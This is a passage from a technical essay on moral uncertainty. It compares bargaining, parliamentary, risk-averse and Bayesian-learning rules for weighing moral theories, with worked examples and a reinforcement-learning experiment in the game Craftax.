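The main attraction of bargaining is that a theory can't dominate just because its stakes are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects don't feel anything. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, roughly a billion for every human. Under the expected-choiceworthiness rule, even a very small credence in insect suffering could require Heiyau to devote almost all her time and money to it. Under the Nash solution, multiplying a theory's scores by a billion has no effect. Suppose she has 1% credence that insects matter, the disagreement point is the worst available scores, and the value of her spending under each theory is proportional to the amount she spends on what matters under that theory. Then insects get 1% of her budget.

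The protection depends on the disagreement point. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in theory 1 and 1% in theory 2. Option A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, and option B is the reverse. If the disagreement point is −100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, then when the agent takes B, the weight on theory 1 is 0.99/100 and the weight on theory 2 is 0.01/1. The second weight is slightly larger, so the agent takes B with certainty, even though it is 99% sure of theory 1. This happens because a breakdown would be so bad on theory 1 that almost any agreement is better.

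Ignoring claims about enormous stakes also has a drawback. When the agent has only two options, the theories are opposed, and the worst scores serve as the disagreement point, the stakes don't affect the Nash solution. The solution can reflect that a choice matters more than usual according to a theory only when the bargain also covers other choices to compare it with, as in Jenny's four plans.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the expected-choiceworthiness rule. Their view had softened by the time they published *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024). Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

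### A marketplace and a parliament

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should divide her money in proportion to her credences. In their moral marketplace, each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares separately or make deals, and the disagreement point is the outcome if they all spend separately.

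In one case, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception charity. If she gives shares $f$, $c$ and $m$ of her money to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the scores are

$$V_1 = 10f - 10c + 3m, \qquad V_2 = -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

Separate spending cancels out and is worth 0 on both theories. Giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 on both, and this is the Nash solution.

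The marketplace uses Nash's original product, without exponents, so credences matter only through the disagreement point. The implicit weight on a theory is therefore one divided by its gain. If Jane had 60% credence in total utilitarianism, separate spending would be worth 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. Bargaining would then give about 12% of the money to fertility and 88% to malaria nets. The expected-choiceworthiness rule would still give everything to malaria nets on these scores, so bargaining can lead to less compromise than averaging.

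When a choice can't be divided, a lottery picks which representative decides. Each representative's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in its theory, and representatives can make deals before the draw. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent is evenly split between a view that counts a canary's life as much as a giraffe's and a view that counts it a quarter as much.

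| Option | Canaries count fully | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Save six giraffes and 12 canaries | 18 | 9 |

Both representatives prefer the third option to the draw, which is worth 15 to one and 7.5 to the other, and the third option is the Nash solution. It also has the highest average score at equal credences, with 13.5 against 12.5 for saving the canaries.

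When no deal is possible, the agent is left with the lottery. An agent with 10% credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people would push with probability 10%. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to take whichever option the lottery makes most probable. With two options and opposed theories, this is a majority vote by credence, so it can produce the same circular preferences as My Favourite Option.

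The marketplace also permits some dominated choices. George is unsure whether to accept Peter Singer's view that he must give his savings to save a child or a commonsense view that lets him buy a car instead. Kaczmarek and colleagues say he may spend the commonsense view's share of his savings on the car, because that view's representative is indifferent and Singer's has nothing to offer in return. They regard this as a welcome limit on how demanding morality can be. But giving everything is better on Singer's view and no worse on the commonsense view, so buying the car maximizes no weighted sum that gives Singer's view positive weight.

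An older proposal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, is to imagine a parliament. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates always believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The majority therefore has a reason to bargain with even a small minority, because it thinks the minority might win.

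Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts both, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. Her favourite theory recommends pork pie, and the option most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams. They expect her parliament to choose lentil curry, which no delegate strongly opposes. This is an informal judgment, since they don't specify how the delegates reach a deal.

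They also argue that a parliament can select compromises that no weighting selects. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 5 on both. No weights make the compromise best. But under the voting procedure that Newberry and Ord prefer, delegates who compared expected scores would also reject it. The delegates believe that the alternative is a lottery between A and B, and every such lottery is worth more than 5 on at least one theory. The parliament would choose the compromise only if its delegates disliked risk or used another voting procedure.

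Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament faces Jenny's problem. If it meets separately for each decision, it can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series, but if it meets once for all decisions, its task is intractable. They recommend convening it for decisions where that seems intuitively appropriate, an approach that is less precise than decisionism but similar in spirit.

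### Learning to maximize a Nash product

A learning program can find the Nash solution by solving a series of ordinary weighted problems:

1. Start with a policy that has a positive gain on every theory.
2. Give each theory the weight $C_i/g_i$, using the current policy's gains.
3. Find the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards.
4. Mix that policy into the current one with whatever probability raises the Nash product most, and return to the second step.

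In the trolley case with 2.2 people and equal credences, suppose the program starts with switching. Utilitarianism's share of the weight is then about 0.94, so pushing maximizes the weighted sum, and the program mixes in pushing with probability 0.4. This raises the product of the gains from 0.6 to 1.08 and lowers utilitarianism's share to 0.75. Doing nothing now maximizes the weighted sum, and mixing in a little of it raises the product to 1.09 and the share to 0.79. The share keeps fluctuating around 10/13, and the product approaches its maximum of 1.2.

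The procedure can't get stuck at a wrong answer, because the logarithm of the product is concave and the achievable returns form a convex set, so any policy that small changes can't improve is the best one. This guarantee assumes that the program solves each weighted problem exactly. The program also has to mix the new policy with the old one in the fourth step. If it replaced the old policy outright, it would alternate forever between pushing and doing nothing, much as variance normalization can.

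*AETDICE*, the 2026 paper in which a sum of logarithms selected an even mixture of actions, uses the same kind of objective, with equal credences and a disagreement point of zero. It takes the logarithm of each expected return. A different rule would calculate the product at the end of each episode and maximize its average. In the trolley case with 2.2 people, the coin toss always ends in an act with a product of zero, whereas switching has a positive product. An agent following this second rule therefore switches even when it can use lotteries, which is a dominated policy that no weighting selects.

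### Independence and fairness

Hänni and Popper call the Nash solution irrational because it violates the independence axiom, the only premise of Harsanyi's theorem that it doesn't satisfy. For example, if one option is worth (1, 0), another is worth (0, 1) and the disagreement point is (0, 0), both options have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them has a positive product. The agent therefore strictly prefers the toss to either option, which independence forbids. The agent that averages the product over episodes satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition.

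Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself. Any rule that differs from maximizing expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms of expected utility theory, so citing the axiom only restates the disagreement. Kaczmarek and colleagues go further and question the analogy with gambling that supports the axiom. In their view, a rule for moral uncertainty should find the best compromise between theories, as a fair procedure does between people, and they see no reason to expect that compromise to be the best gamble as well.

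The appeal to compromise supports the Nash formula less than it seems to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who wants to divide a donation between a poverty charity and an animal charity. If each theory values the money in proportion to the amount, splitting it is a Nash solution, but so is tossing a coin for the whole sum, because both give the same expected scores. People who feel drawn to splitting rarely feel that a coin toss would do as well, so the formula doesn't capture why they want to split, even though it recommends splitting.

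Fairness also can't justify Hänni and Popper's two coin tosses. They leave the agent with 1.5 by the first theory and 1 by the second, when it could have had 2 and 1. A spokesman for the first theory would therefore object, and a spokesman for the second would have no reason to defend them. If the agent bargains over both decisions together, it gets 2 and 1, and the charge of irrationality is much weaker. But it must then keep to the agreement. If it took the (0, 1) outcome in the first decision and then bargained afresh over the second, it would toss a coin, and the first theory's spokesman would have conceded the first decision and got nothing in return. To prevent this, the agent has to remember the deal or keep the weights that came out of it.

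## Aversion to moral risk: concave, worst-case and regret rules

Caution, like fairness between theories, can motivate compromise. An agent with equal credence in two theories may turn down an option worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other because it doesn't want a 50% chance of doing something worthless. The expected-choiceworthiness rule can't represent this reluctance, so a cautious agent has to drop the proof's fifth premise, neutrality about how value is spread across theories.

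It can do so in several ways. In these rules, $V_i$ is an option's score on theory $i$, and $C_i$ is the agent's credence in that theory.

- A concave rule maximizes $\sum_i C_i f(V_i)$, where $f$ is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. (The Nash product is a rule of this kind, with a logarithm as $f$.)
- The worst-case rule, or maximin, maximizes the lowest $V_i$ among theories with positive credence.
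- A CVaR rule, short for "conditional value at risk", averages only the scores in the worst share $\alpha$ of the probability. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it becomes the worst-case rule.
- Minimax regret measures how far an option falls short of the best available score on each theory, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible.

### Final outcomes or expected scores

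Suppose three options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two equally credible theories. The first two, the extremes, each average 0.5, and the third, a compromise, averages 0.45, so an agent that follows the expected-choiceworthiness rule picks an extreme. If the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the extremes, a cautious rule's answer can depend on whether the agent applies it to the scores after the coin has landed or to each theory's expected score before the toss.

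| Rule | Either extreme | Compromise | Coin toss, by final outcomes | Coin toss, by expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 60% | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the square-root rule, an extreme is worth half of √1 plus half of √0, which is 0.5, and the compromise is worth √0.45, or about 0.67. The toss always ends in one of the extremes, so if the agent applies the rule to final outcomes, the toss is also worth 0.5 and the agent takes the compromise. If the agent instead applies the rule to expected scores, the toss scores 0.5 on each theory and is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so the agent tosses the coin.

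The other cautious rules in the table follow the same pattern. An agent that judges by final outcomes chooses a compromise that is worse in expectation, on both theories, than a lottery it could have chosen. The compromise is therefore off the Pareto front, so no weights select it and the rule fails even the weak reading of the claim. With the square root, this happens whenever the compromise is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 on both theories.

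An agent that applies the square root to expected scores never makes a dominated choice, because a higher expected score on any theory raises the total. If lotteries are available, each of its choices therefore has implicit weights. But like the Nash solution, it violates the independence axiom. The agent that judges by final outcomes satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition.

An agent that judges by final outcomes still maximizes a fixed linear weighting of rewards, but not of the rewards that the theories started with. If the agent remembers its scores so far, each theory's reward can be redefined as the square root of its total score, given at the end, with the credences as weights.

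An agent that chooses the compromise over the toss overrules a judgment on which its two theories agree, since the toss has the higher expected score on both and the agent is certain that one of them is true. One can defend the compromise on the grounds that the toss leaves the agent with a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0, exactly as either extreme does, and plenty of sensible people would take a sure £45 over an even chance of £100. But those people are not rejecting the advice of someone who is bound to be right.

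### The weights behind cautious choices

An agent that applies a concave function $f$ to expected scores implicitly gives theory $i$ the weight $C_i f'(V_i)$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. With a square root, that weight is proportional to $C_i/\sqrt{V_i}$, so a theory counts for more when the chosen policy does badly on it. Hänni and Popper's pair of decisions shows that the weights don't stay fixed. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent tosses a fair coin, which a linear weighting would allow only with weights of 1 to 1. Between (2, 0) and (0, 1), it takes the first option with probability 2/3, which would require weights of 1 to 2. The square root is more sensitive to the larger stake than Nash bargaining, which leads to a fair coin toss both times, but no fixed linear weighting reproduces either rule's choices.

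The worst-case rule's weights come from a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann. If the agent can use lotteries, then

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i^\pi \;=\; \min_{\mathbf w} \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi.$$

An agent that maximizes its worst expected score thus behaves like an averaging agent with the least favourable credences, those that make its best achievable average as low as possible. With ten people on the main track, it pushes with probability 1/4 and otherwise switches, which gives an expected score of −1.75 under both utilitarianism and deontology. That lottery is optimal for an averaging agent only if the weight on utilitarianism is 3/4. With 2.2 people, it pushes with probability 0.42 and otherwise does nothing, which requires a weight of 10/13, so no single weight fits both choices.

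The agent's actual credences don't appear in the theorem. Someone who is 99.9% sure of utilitarianism and someone 99.9% sure of deontology would use the same lottery. A theory with a credence of one in a billion would determine every decision if its scores were low enough.

CVaR limits this distortion. An agent that averages over the worst share $\alpha$ of the probability evaluates each option with the least favourable weights that give no theory more than $C_i/\alpha$. For example, if an agent has 10% credence in utilitarianism and considers the worst half of the probability, utilitarianism can get a weight of at most 20%. With ten people on the track, an agent that maximizes the ordinary average would do nothing, because doing nothing averages −1 and switching averages −1.1. Over the worst half of the probability, doing nothing averages −2 and switching averages −1.2, so the cautious agent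 switches.

Most of these rules also need more information than an average does. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, note that the standard rule requires comparable units across theories but not comparable levels. The worst-case rule needs both. In the trolley case with ten people, it ranks switching first among the three acts because switching's lowest score is only −2. Subtracting 10 from every deontological score leaves deontology unchanged, since its zero point is arbitrary, but the lowest scores become −14 for pushing, −11 for switching and −10 for doing nothing, so the rule now favors doing nothing.

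Regret avoids this problem, because subtracting a constant from all of a theory's scores doesn't change any shortfall. Adding an option that every theory ranks last, such as the doomsday square, has no effect either, because shortfalls are measured from each theory's best score. But adding an option that one theory ranks first can change the choice even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose we add a fourth option worth (−5, 2) to the earlier three. The best score on the second theory rises from 1 to 2. The largest regrets become 2, 1 and 1.55 for the original options and 6 for the new one, so an agent that would have taken the compromise now takes (0, 1).

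The Chebyshev rule that Qiu and colleagues recommend is minimax regret with a weight on each theory's shortfall. They show that a designer can reach every policy on the Pareto front by varying these weights, even if the agent can't use lotteries. In the trolley case with 2.2 people, the shortfalls under the two theories are 0 and 4 for pushing, 1 and 1 for switching, and 1.2 and 0 for doing nothing. Equal weights select switching, which no linear weighting selects. This flexibility is useful to a designer who wants a particular compromise, but it doesn't explain why that compromise is the right response to moral uncertainty.

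### Whether to be cautious about moral risk

MacAskill and colleagues argued for averaging by analogy with expected utility theory. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, points out a gap in arguments of this kind. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent maximizes the average of some function of the outcomes, which may be the square root of their moral value. The axioms allow risk aversion, so they can't by themselves establish that the agent should average the value itself.

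Zhao also quotes the philosopher Rosenthal, who thinks that risking a moral catastrophe is sometimes reckless in a way that taking a small moral risk is not, even when both acts have the same expected choiceworthiness. For example, one act might be either extremely choiceworthy or morally horrific, while the other is about equally likely to be mildly good or mildly bad. A defender of averaging can answer that the score for the worst case already includes its horror. If the catastrophe seems worse than its score suggests, the score is wrong, and discounting the option again for being risky counts the same harm twice. This answer is strong when the scores are still open to revision, but it won't persuade someone who accepts the scores and still thinks that their spread matters.

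For ordinary risks, Zhao offers a different argument for averaging. Suppose a rescuer can either take a 50% chance of saving ten trapped hikers or save four for certain. Many people would choose the safe option if they faced this choice once. But over a hundred independent choices of this kind, always taking the risky option would have only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people in total than always taking the safe one. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a long series of choices in which everyone maximizes expected value, and that this preference should guide each choice in the series.

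Zhao sets moral uncertainty aside, and the argument doesn't carry over to it easily. Independent risks tend to cancel out over many decisions, but the same moral theory is true in all of them, so an agent that has misjudged which theory is true repeats the mistake each time. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and each choice is between a risky option worth 3 on one theory and 0 on the other, and a safe option worth 1 on both. After a hundred choices, the risky option has a total of 300 on one theory and 0 on the other, while the safe option has 100 on both. The chance that the risky option does worse is still 50%.

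A long series can also help a cautious agent by letting it alternate between extremes. If the agent faces the choice among (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) a hundred times, alternating between the first two gives it 50 on both theories, while taking the compromise every time gives it only 45 on both. An agent that is cautious in each decision separately therefore ends up with a dominated series, much as Jenny did when she bargained over her two choices one at a time.

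Dietrich and Jabarian consider the theories' own attitudes to risk. In their example, an agent has equal credence in two theories that both dislike gambles. The first option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The second is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both theories and one worth 0 on both. Each theory values this toss at 1 instead of its average of 2. An agent maximizing "expected value" can then average any one of four different quantities.

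| What the agent averages | Moral risk only | Coin toss only |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's value for the option (the standard rule) | 2 | 1 |
| Each theory's value for the final outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Each theory's value for the gamble created by both kinds of uncertainty | 1 | 1 |
| Each theory's value for the moral gamble that remains once the outcome is known | 1 | 2 |

Both options give the agent an even chance of 4 or 0, but the standard rule makes a deduction for risk only when the risk comes from the coin. An agent who follows this rule therefore ignores moral risk, despite being certain that caution is correct. In an earlier version of the article, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) gave a conditional defence of the rule in the third row, because its attitude to risk is based on the agent's beliefs about risk instead of being built into the rule.

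One could object that a theory's attitude to coin tosses doesn't extend to doubts about the theory itself. The view that doctors shouldn't gamble with patients' lives is about how to treat patients, and it may have no implications for someone unsure whether it is right. Dietrich and Jabarian also leave open what their principle requires when some credible theories are risk-averse and others aren't.

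The example matters for the claim about fixed weights because a reward function can't separate a theory's valuation of outcomes from its attitude to risk. A learning agent responds only to expected reward. Suppose a theory values a gamble by averaging the square roots of the outcomes and squaring the result, which gives 1 for the toss above. Its reward then has to be the square root of the outcome. The credence-weighted sum of these rewards is 1 for both options, so the agent is equally cautious about coins and about morality, as in the third row. The standard rule prefers the first option, so it differs from the weighted sum of rewards for risk-averse theories like these. If the theories are risk-neutral, all four rules agree, and Dietrich and Jabarian's principle gives the agent no reason for caution.

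Some philosophers reject averaging for reasons unrelated to caution. *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) gives a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney) defends hedging on the ground that the requirements of rationality derive from an agent's beliefs about how choiceworthy its options are. That argument supports taking several theories into account, but an agent could do so with an average or with a concave rule such as a square root. Tarsney adds that the content of the theories should determine how the agent combines them, which could allow the agent to defer to the theories' own attitudes to risk.

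### Cautious agents in practice

A program that has several candidate reward functions, and doesn't know which is right, may also have to choose between maximizing the mean score and maximizing the lowest one. Suppose three reward models, fitted to people's comparisons of chatbot answers, score one answer at 9, 8 and 1 and another at 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher mean, 6 against 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 against 1. The worst-case rule is sensible if the high scores come from a flaw that two of the models share. But comparisons don't fix each model's zero point, because adding the same number to all of a model's rewards doesn't change the choices it predicts. The lowest score therefore means little unless someone has first aligned the zero points, while the mean ranks the answers the same way with or without alignment.

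*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests whether it matters at what point an agent applies a curved function. The agents played Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and exploring. In one dilemma, killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food, but agents can also farm. An agent with no ethical penalty killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes and had a mean return of about 37.

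One of the trained agents had a budget of one killing per episode. Its game score counted almost fully while it stayed within the budget and hardly at all once it went over. To train this agent with a standard algorithm, Singh and colleagues made each step's reward the change in this curved function of game score and killings, and let the agent observe its running totals. A second agent had a limit on its average number of killings, enforced by a penalty that was adjusted during training. A third maximized a fixed weighted sum of game reward and ethical penalty.

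| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with a killing | Episodes with more than one | Mean killings in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weights | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

All the methods lie on the same front when mean return is plotted against mean violation rate. Singh and colleagues expected this, since some linear weighting can reach any point on a front of averages. The methods differ only in how the killings are distributed across episodes. A linearly weighted agent that observed the same running totals as the budget agent didn't reproduce its result, which suggests that the objective, not the extra information, made the difference.

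The size of the effect is less clear than the last column suggests. The fixed-weight agent killed more often overall, with 0.0030 violations per step against 0.0017 for the budget agent, and this explains part of its longer tail. Singh and colleagues regard the comparison as generous to the fixed-weight agent because its return was higher. The agent with the average limit is a closer match, at 0.0016, and its worst episodes were only slightly worse than the budget agent's. In a second dilemma, about cutting down too many trees, the gap between these two methods was much larger, at 1.14 against 3.73 violations in the worst tenth of episodes. One of the three training runs for a fixed-weight agent collapsed in that dilemma, and every result comes from a single game.

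The agents in Craftax had no credences and no doubt about what counted as a violation. CVaR, the figure in the last column, served only to evaluate them. A budget for each episode protects against unlucky episodes, not against a false moral theory. If an absolute ban on killing animals is the true theory, the agent with this budget broke it in 56% of episodes, more often than the agent that only had to keep its average down.

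## Moral learning: weights that change with evidence

Voting, bargaining and cautious rules can depart from fixed weights even if the agent's credences never change. The expected-choiceworthiness rule can do so only if one of the proof's premises fails. Two of those premises concern learning. One is that the theories agree on how the world responds to actions, and the other is that nothing the agent observes changes its credences. If both fail, the agent still averages the theories' scores by credence, but its credences change with what it observes.

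### One step of Bayes' rule

Suppose an agent has equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology and asks itself whether pushing the man in front of the trolley is wrong. The intuition that it is wrong has probability 0.9 if deontology is true and 0.3 if utilitarianism is true. If $P_i(o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ under theory $i$, Bayes' rule gives the new credence

$$C_i' = \frac{C_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j C_j\,P_j(o)}.$$

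If pushing seems wrong, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for deontology and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for utilitarianism, so the new credences are 0.75 and 0.25. If pushing doesn't seem wrong, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the credences become 0.125 and 0.875.

With ten people on the main track, the agent pushes only if the weight on utilitarianism is at least 3/4. It therefore switches if pushing seems wrong and pushes if it doesn't, although each theory's scores for the three acts are the same in both cases. With a fixed weight of exactly 3/4, pushing and switching would tie, so both would be permitted, but the agent would have no reason to let the intuition decide between them.

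The agent can't expect in advance that its credences will drift in a particular direction. The overall chance that pushing seems wrong is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the expected new credence in deontology is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before. In general, if $P(o)$ is the overall probability of $o$,

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\frac{C_i\,P_i(o)}{P(o)} = C_i\sum_o P_i(o) = C_i.$$

An agent that expected its credence in deontology to rise would have a reason to raise it now. Learning therefore differs from the steady shift of weight towards theories with larger discount factors, which an agent can predict exactly.

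The agent's average credence in deontology stays at 0.5 only when it is calculated with the agent's own probabilities, which are split between the two theories. If deontology is true, that credence rises on average to about 0.69, and if utilitarianism is true, it falls to about 0.31. So someone certain of either theory would expect the evidence to favour that theory.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

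Critch and Russell use such a bet to show how an agent that serves people with different predictions should change its weights. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

| Policy | Alice's expected value | Bob's expected value |
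|---|---|---|
| Cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Give it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second policy, so both prefer it to an equal split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values can't carry out this policy. Let $r$ be the weight on Alice. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it to Alice is worth $30r$, halving it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$.

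- If $r$ is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake, and Alice expects 0.
- If $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake, and each expects 20.
- If $r$ is above 2/3, Alice always gets the cake, and Bob expects 0.
- If $r$ is exactly 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it to Bob. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half, so she expects at most 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3.

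No value of $r$ gives both of them 27, and every value leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

Critch and Russell's theorem describes the weights that do work. Let $h_t$ be the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and let $P_i(o_{\le t}\mid a_{<t})$ be the probability that party $i$ would have given to the observations, given the actions taken. A policy with full memory is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are initial weights $w_i\ge 0$, summing to one, such that after every history the agent's choice of action $a$ maximizes

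$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(o_{\le t}\mid a_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_i[U_i\mid h_t,a].$$

Here $U_i$ is party $i$'s utility, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average over what party $i$ predicts will happen next. The agent therefore uses each party's own predictions to evaluate that party's interests, and multiplies each party's initial weight by how well that party predicted the observations. The utilities don't have to add up over time, so this result doesn't depend on the proof's first premise. It assumes that the parties know each other's predictions and don't want to revise their own.

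If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is then above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. The robot carries out the same bet for any initial weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

The proof treats the weights as the probabilities of the hidden coin toss from the second section, except that the coin now determines both whose utility counts and whose predictions are correct. An agent facing this single problem does best by acting at each step on its updated probabilities for the coin. The factors in the formula come from updating those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

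As a corollary, when parties make the same predictions, their factors are equal and cancel out, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Between two people, the bet is worrying because it produces a total value of 30 whatever the true chance of red, whereas halving the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the colour. This is less worrying for moral theories, because their scores aren't benefits to different people that can be added up, and if one theory is true, only its scores matter.

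*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, interprets the shifting weights in two ways. They can settle bets, or they can be a form of "moral realism with Bayesian updating", in which the agent learns which utility function is correct. Critch finds the second interpretation a little unnatural because the hidden coin links how the world works to what someone ought to pursue. Alice's love of cake, for example, has nothing to do with the cake being red. The link is harder to dismiss for moral theories, because there could be no moral evidence without some connection between what is right and what an agent observes.

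### Intuitions as measurements

By the corollary, moral learning changes the weights only if moral theories disagree about something the agent can observe. They agree about how often a switch jams, for example, so observing jams doesn't change the agent's credences in the theories, and the weights stay fixed.

Hänni and Popper argue that moral theories do differ in one kind of prediction, about what people's moral intuitions will be. They follow the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom they credit with first suggesting Bayesian updating on intuitions, and treat intuition as an instrument that measures moral facts imperfectly. In their model, the state of the world includes moral facts that never change, along with facts about how the agent's intuition misreads them. When the agent contemplates a moral proposition, it receives the verdict "true" or "false". The theories agree about everything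 non-moral, so the probabilities of ordinary observations cancel out of Critch and Russell's formula. After $r$ verdicts $b_1,\dots,b_r$, the weight on theory $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i\,P_i(b_1,\dots,b_r).$$

Hänni and Popper's running example is a choice of meal. Eating meat is worth −90 on a theory that counts animals' welfare equally with humans', and 10 on a theory that ignores it. A vegetarian meal is worth 0 on both. With credence $p$ in the first theory, eating meat has an expected choiceworthiness of $10-100p$, so the agent eats meat only if $p$ is below 10%. Suppose $p$ is 5% and the agent then has the intuition that eating meat would be wrong. As before, the probability of having this intuition is 0.9 if animals count and 0.3 if they don't. The agent's credence that animals count rises to about 14%, so it chooses the vegetarian meal.

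Suppose the agent now asks whether it would also be wrong to eat meat as a late-night snack and at three further meals, and answers "wrong" each time. If it treats these four answers and the one about dinner as independent, its credence that animals count rises from 5% to about 93%. This is far too much, because an intuition that is mistaken about dinner is probably mistaken about the other meals too, so one error could explain all five answers even if animals don't count. If the first answer makes the other four nearly certain whether or not animals count, those four add almost no evidence, and the credence stays at the roughly 14% it reached after the first.

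The formula can handle such cases, since it uses the joint probability of all the verdicts. But someone has to specify which errors are correlated, and Hänni and Popper leave open how to find out. They also ask whether morality has only a limited number of independent dimensions, such as freedom against order. If so, an agent might eventually work out which dimensions its intuition is faulty on. It would then learn nothing from further intuitions, and its weights would stay fixed.

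Theories may also differ about how reliable intuition is. If one theory implies that 10% of intuitions are mistaken and another implies 1%, an intuition that contradicts both is ten times as probable under the first. An advocate can therefore protect a theory from intuitions that contradict it by adding that intuition is unreliable, but intuitions that agree with the theory then support it less.

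A sceptic can object to Hänni and Popper's whole model on the grounds that intuitions are caused by biology and upbringing. If those causes would have produced the same intuition whichever moral theory was true, then every theory should give it the same probability, and it isn't evidence for any of them. The model assumes otherwise. Hänni and Popper say that a moral realist can think of intuitions as giving access to moral facts, and that an antirealist can think of them as evidence about the agent's underlying reflective preferences. The second reading makes the causal link easier to explain, because a person's preferences plausibly affect their intuitions. But the agent then learns about itself, and "the true theory" means the one that fits its considered preferences. Whether learning changes the weights therefore depends on an unsettled question about what intuitions are.

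### When the favourite theory changes

Hänni and Popper claim that, under their model, any rational policy for a sequence of moral decisions, meaning one that is Pareto-optimal in the theorem's sense, is close to maximizing expected choiceworthiness with Bayesian updating. If the initial weights are the agent's credences, its later weights are proportional to its updated credences. The match may not be exact, because the theorem constrains only the agent's choices in situations it might meet and doesn't require the agent to be indifferent between options that tie. As in a single decision, making the initial weights match may require adjusting the credences or the theories' scales.

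An agent that commits to one theory forever also satisfies the theorem, with an initial weight of one on that theory, but an agent that always follows its current favourite theory generally doesn't. Suppose an agent of the second kind starts with 60% credence in theory 1 and 40% in theory 2, and makes two decisions. In the first, it can gain 1 on theory 1 or 10 on theory 2. In the second, it can gain 10 on theory 1 or 1 on theory 2. Between the decisions, it consults an intuition that supports theory 2 with probability 0.3 if theory 1 is true and 0.9 if theory 2 is true. If the intuition supports theory 2, the agent's credence in theory 2 rises to two thirds, and its favourite changes.

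| Policy | Expected gain on theory 1 | Expected gain on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current favourite | 8 | 0.9 |
| Take the option with the larger gain each time | 10 | 10 |

An agent that follows its favourite theory gains 1 on theory 1 in the first decision. It gains 10 more in the second only if its favourite hasn't changed, which has probability 0.7 if theory 1 is true. On theory 2, it gains nothing in the first decision and gains 1 in the second with probability 0.9. Representatives of the two theories would have agreed to trade the first decision for the second.

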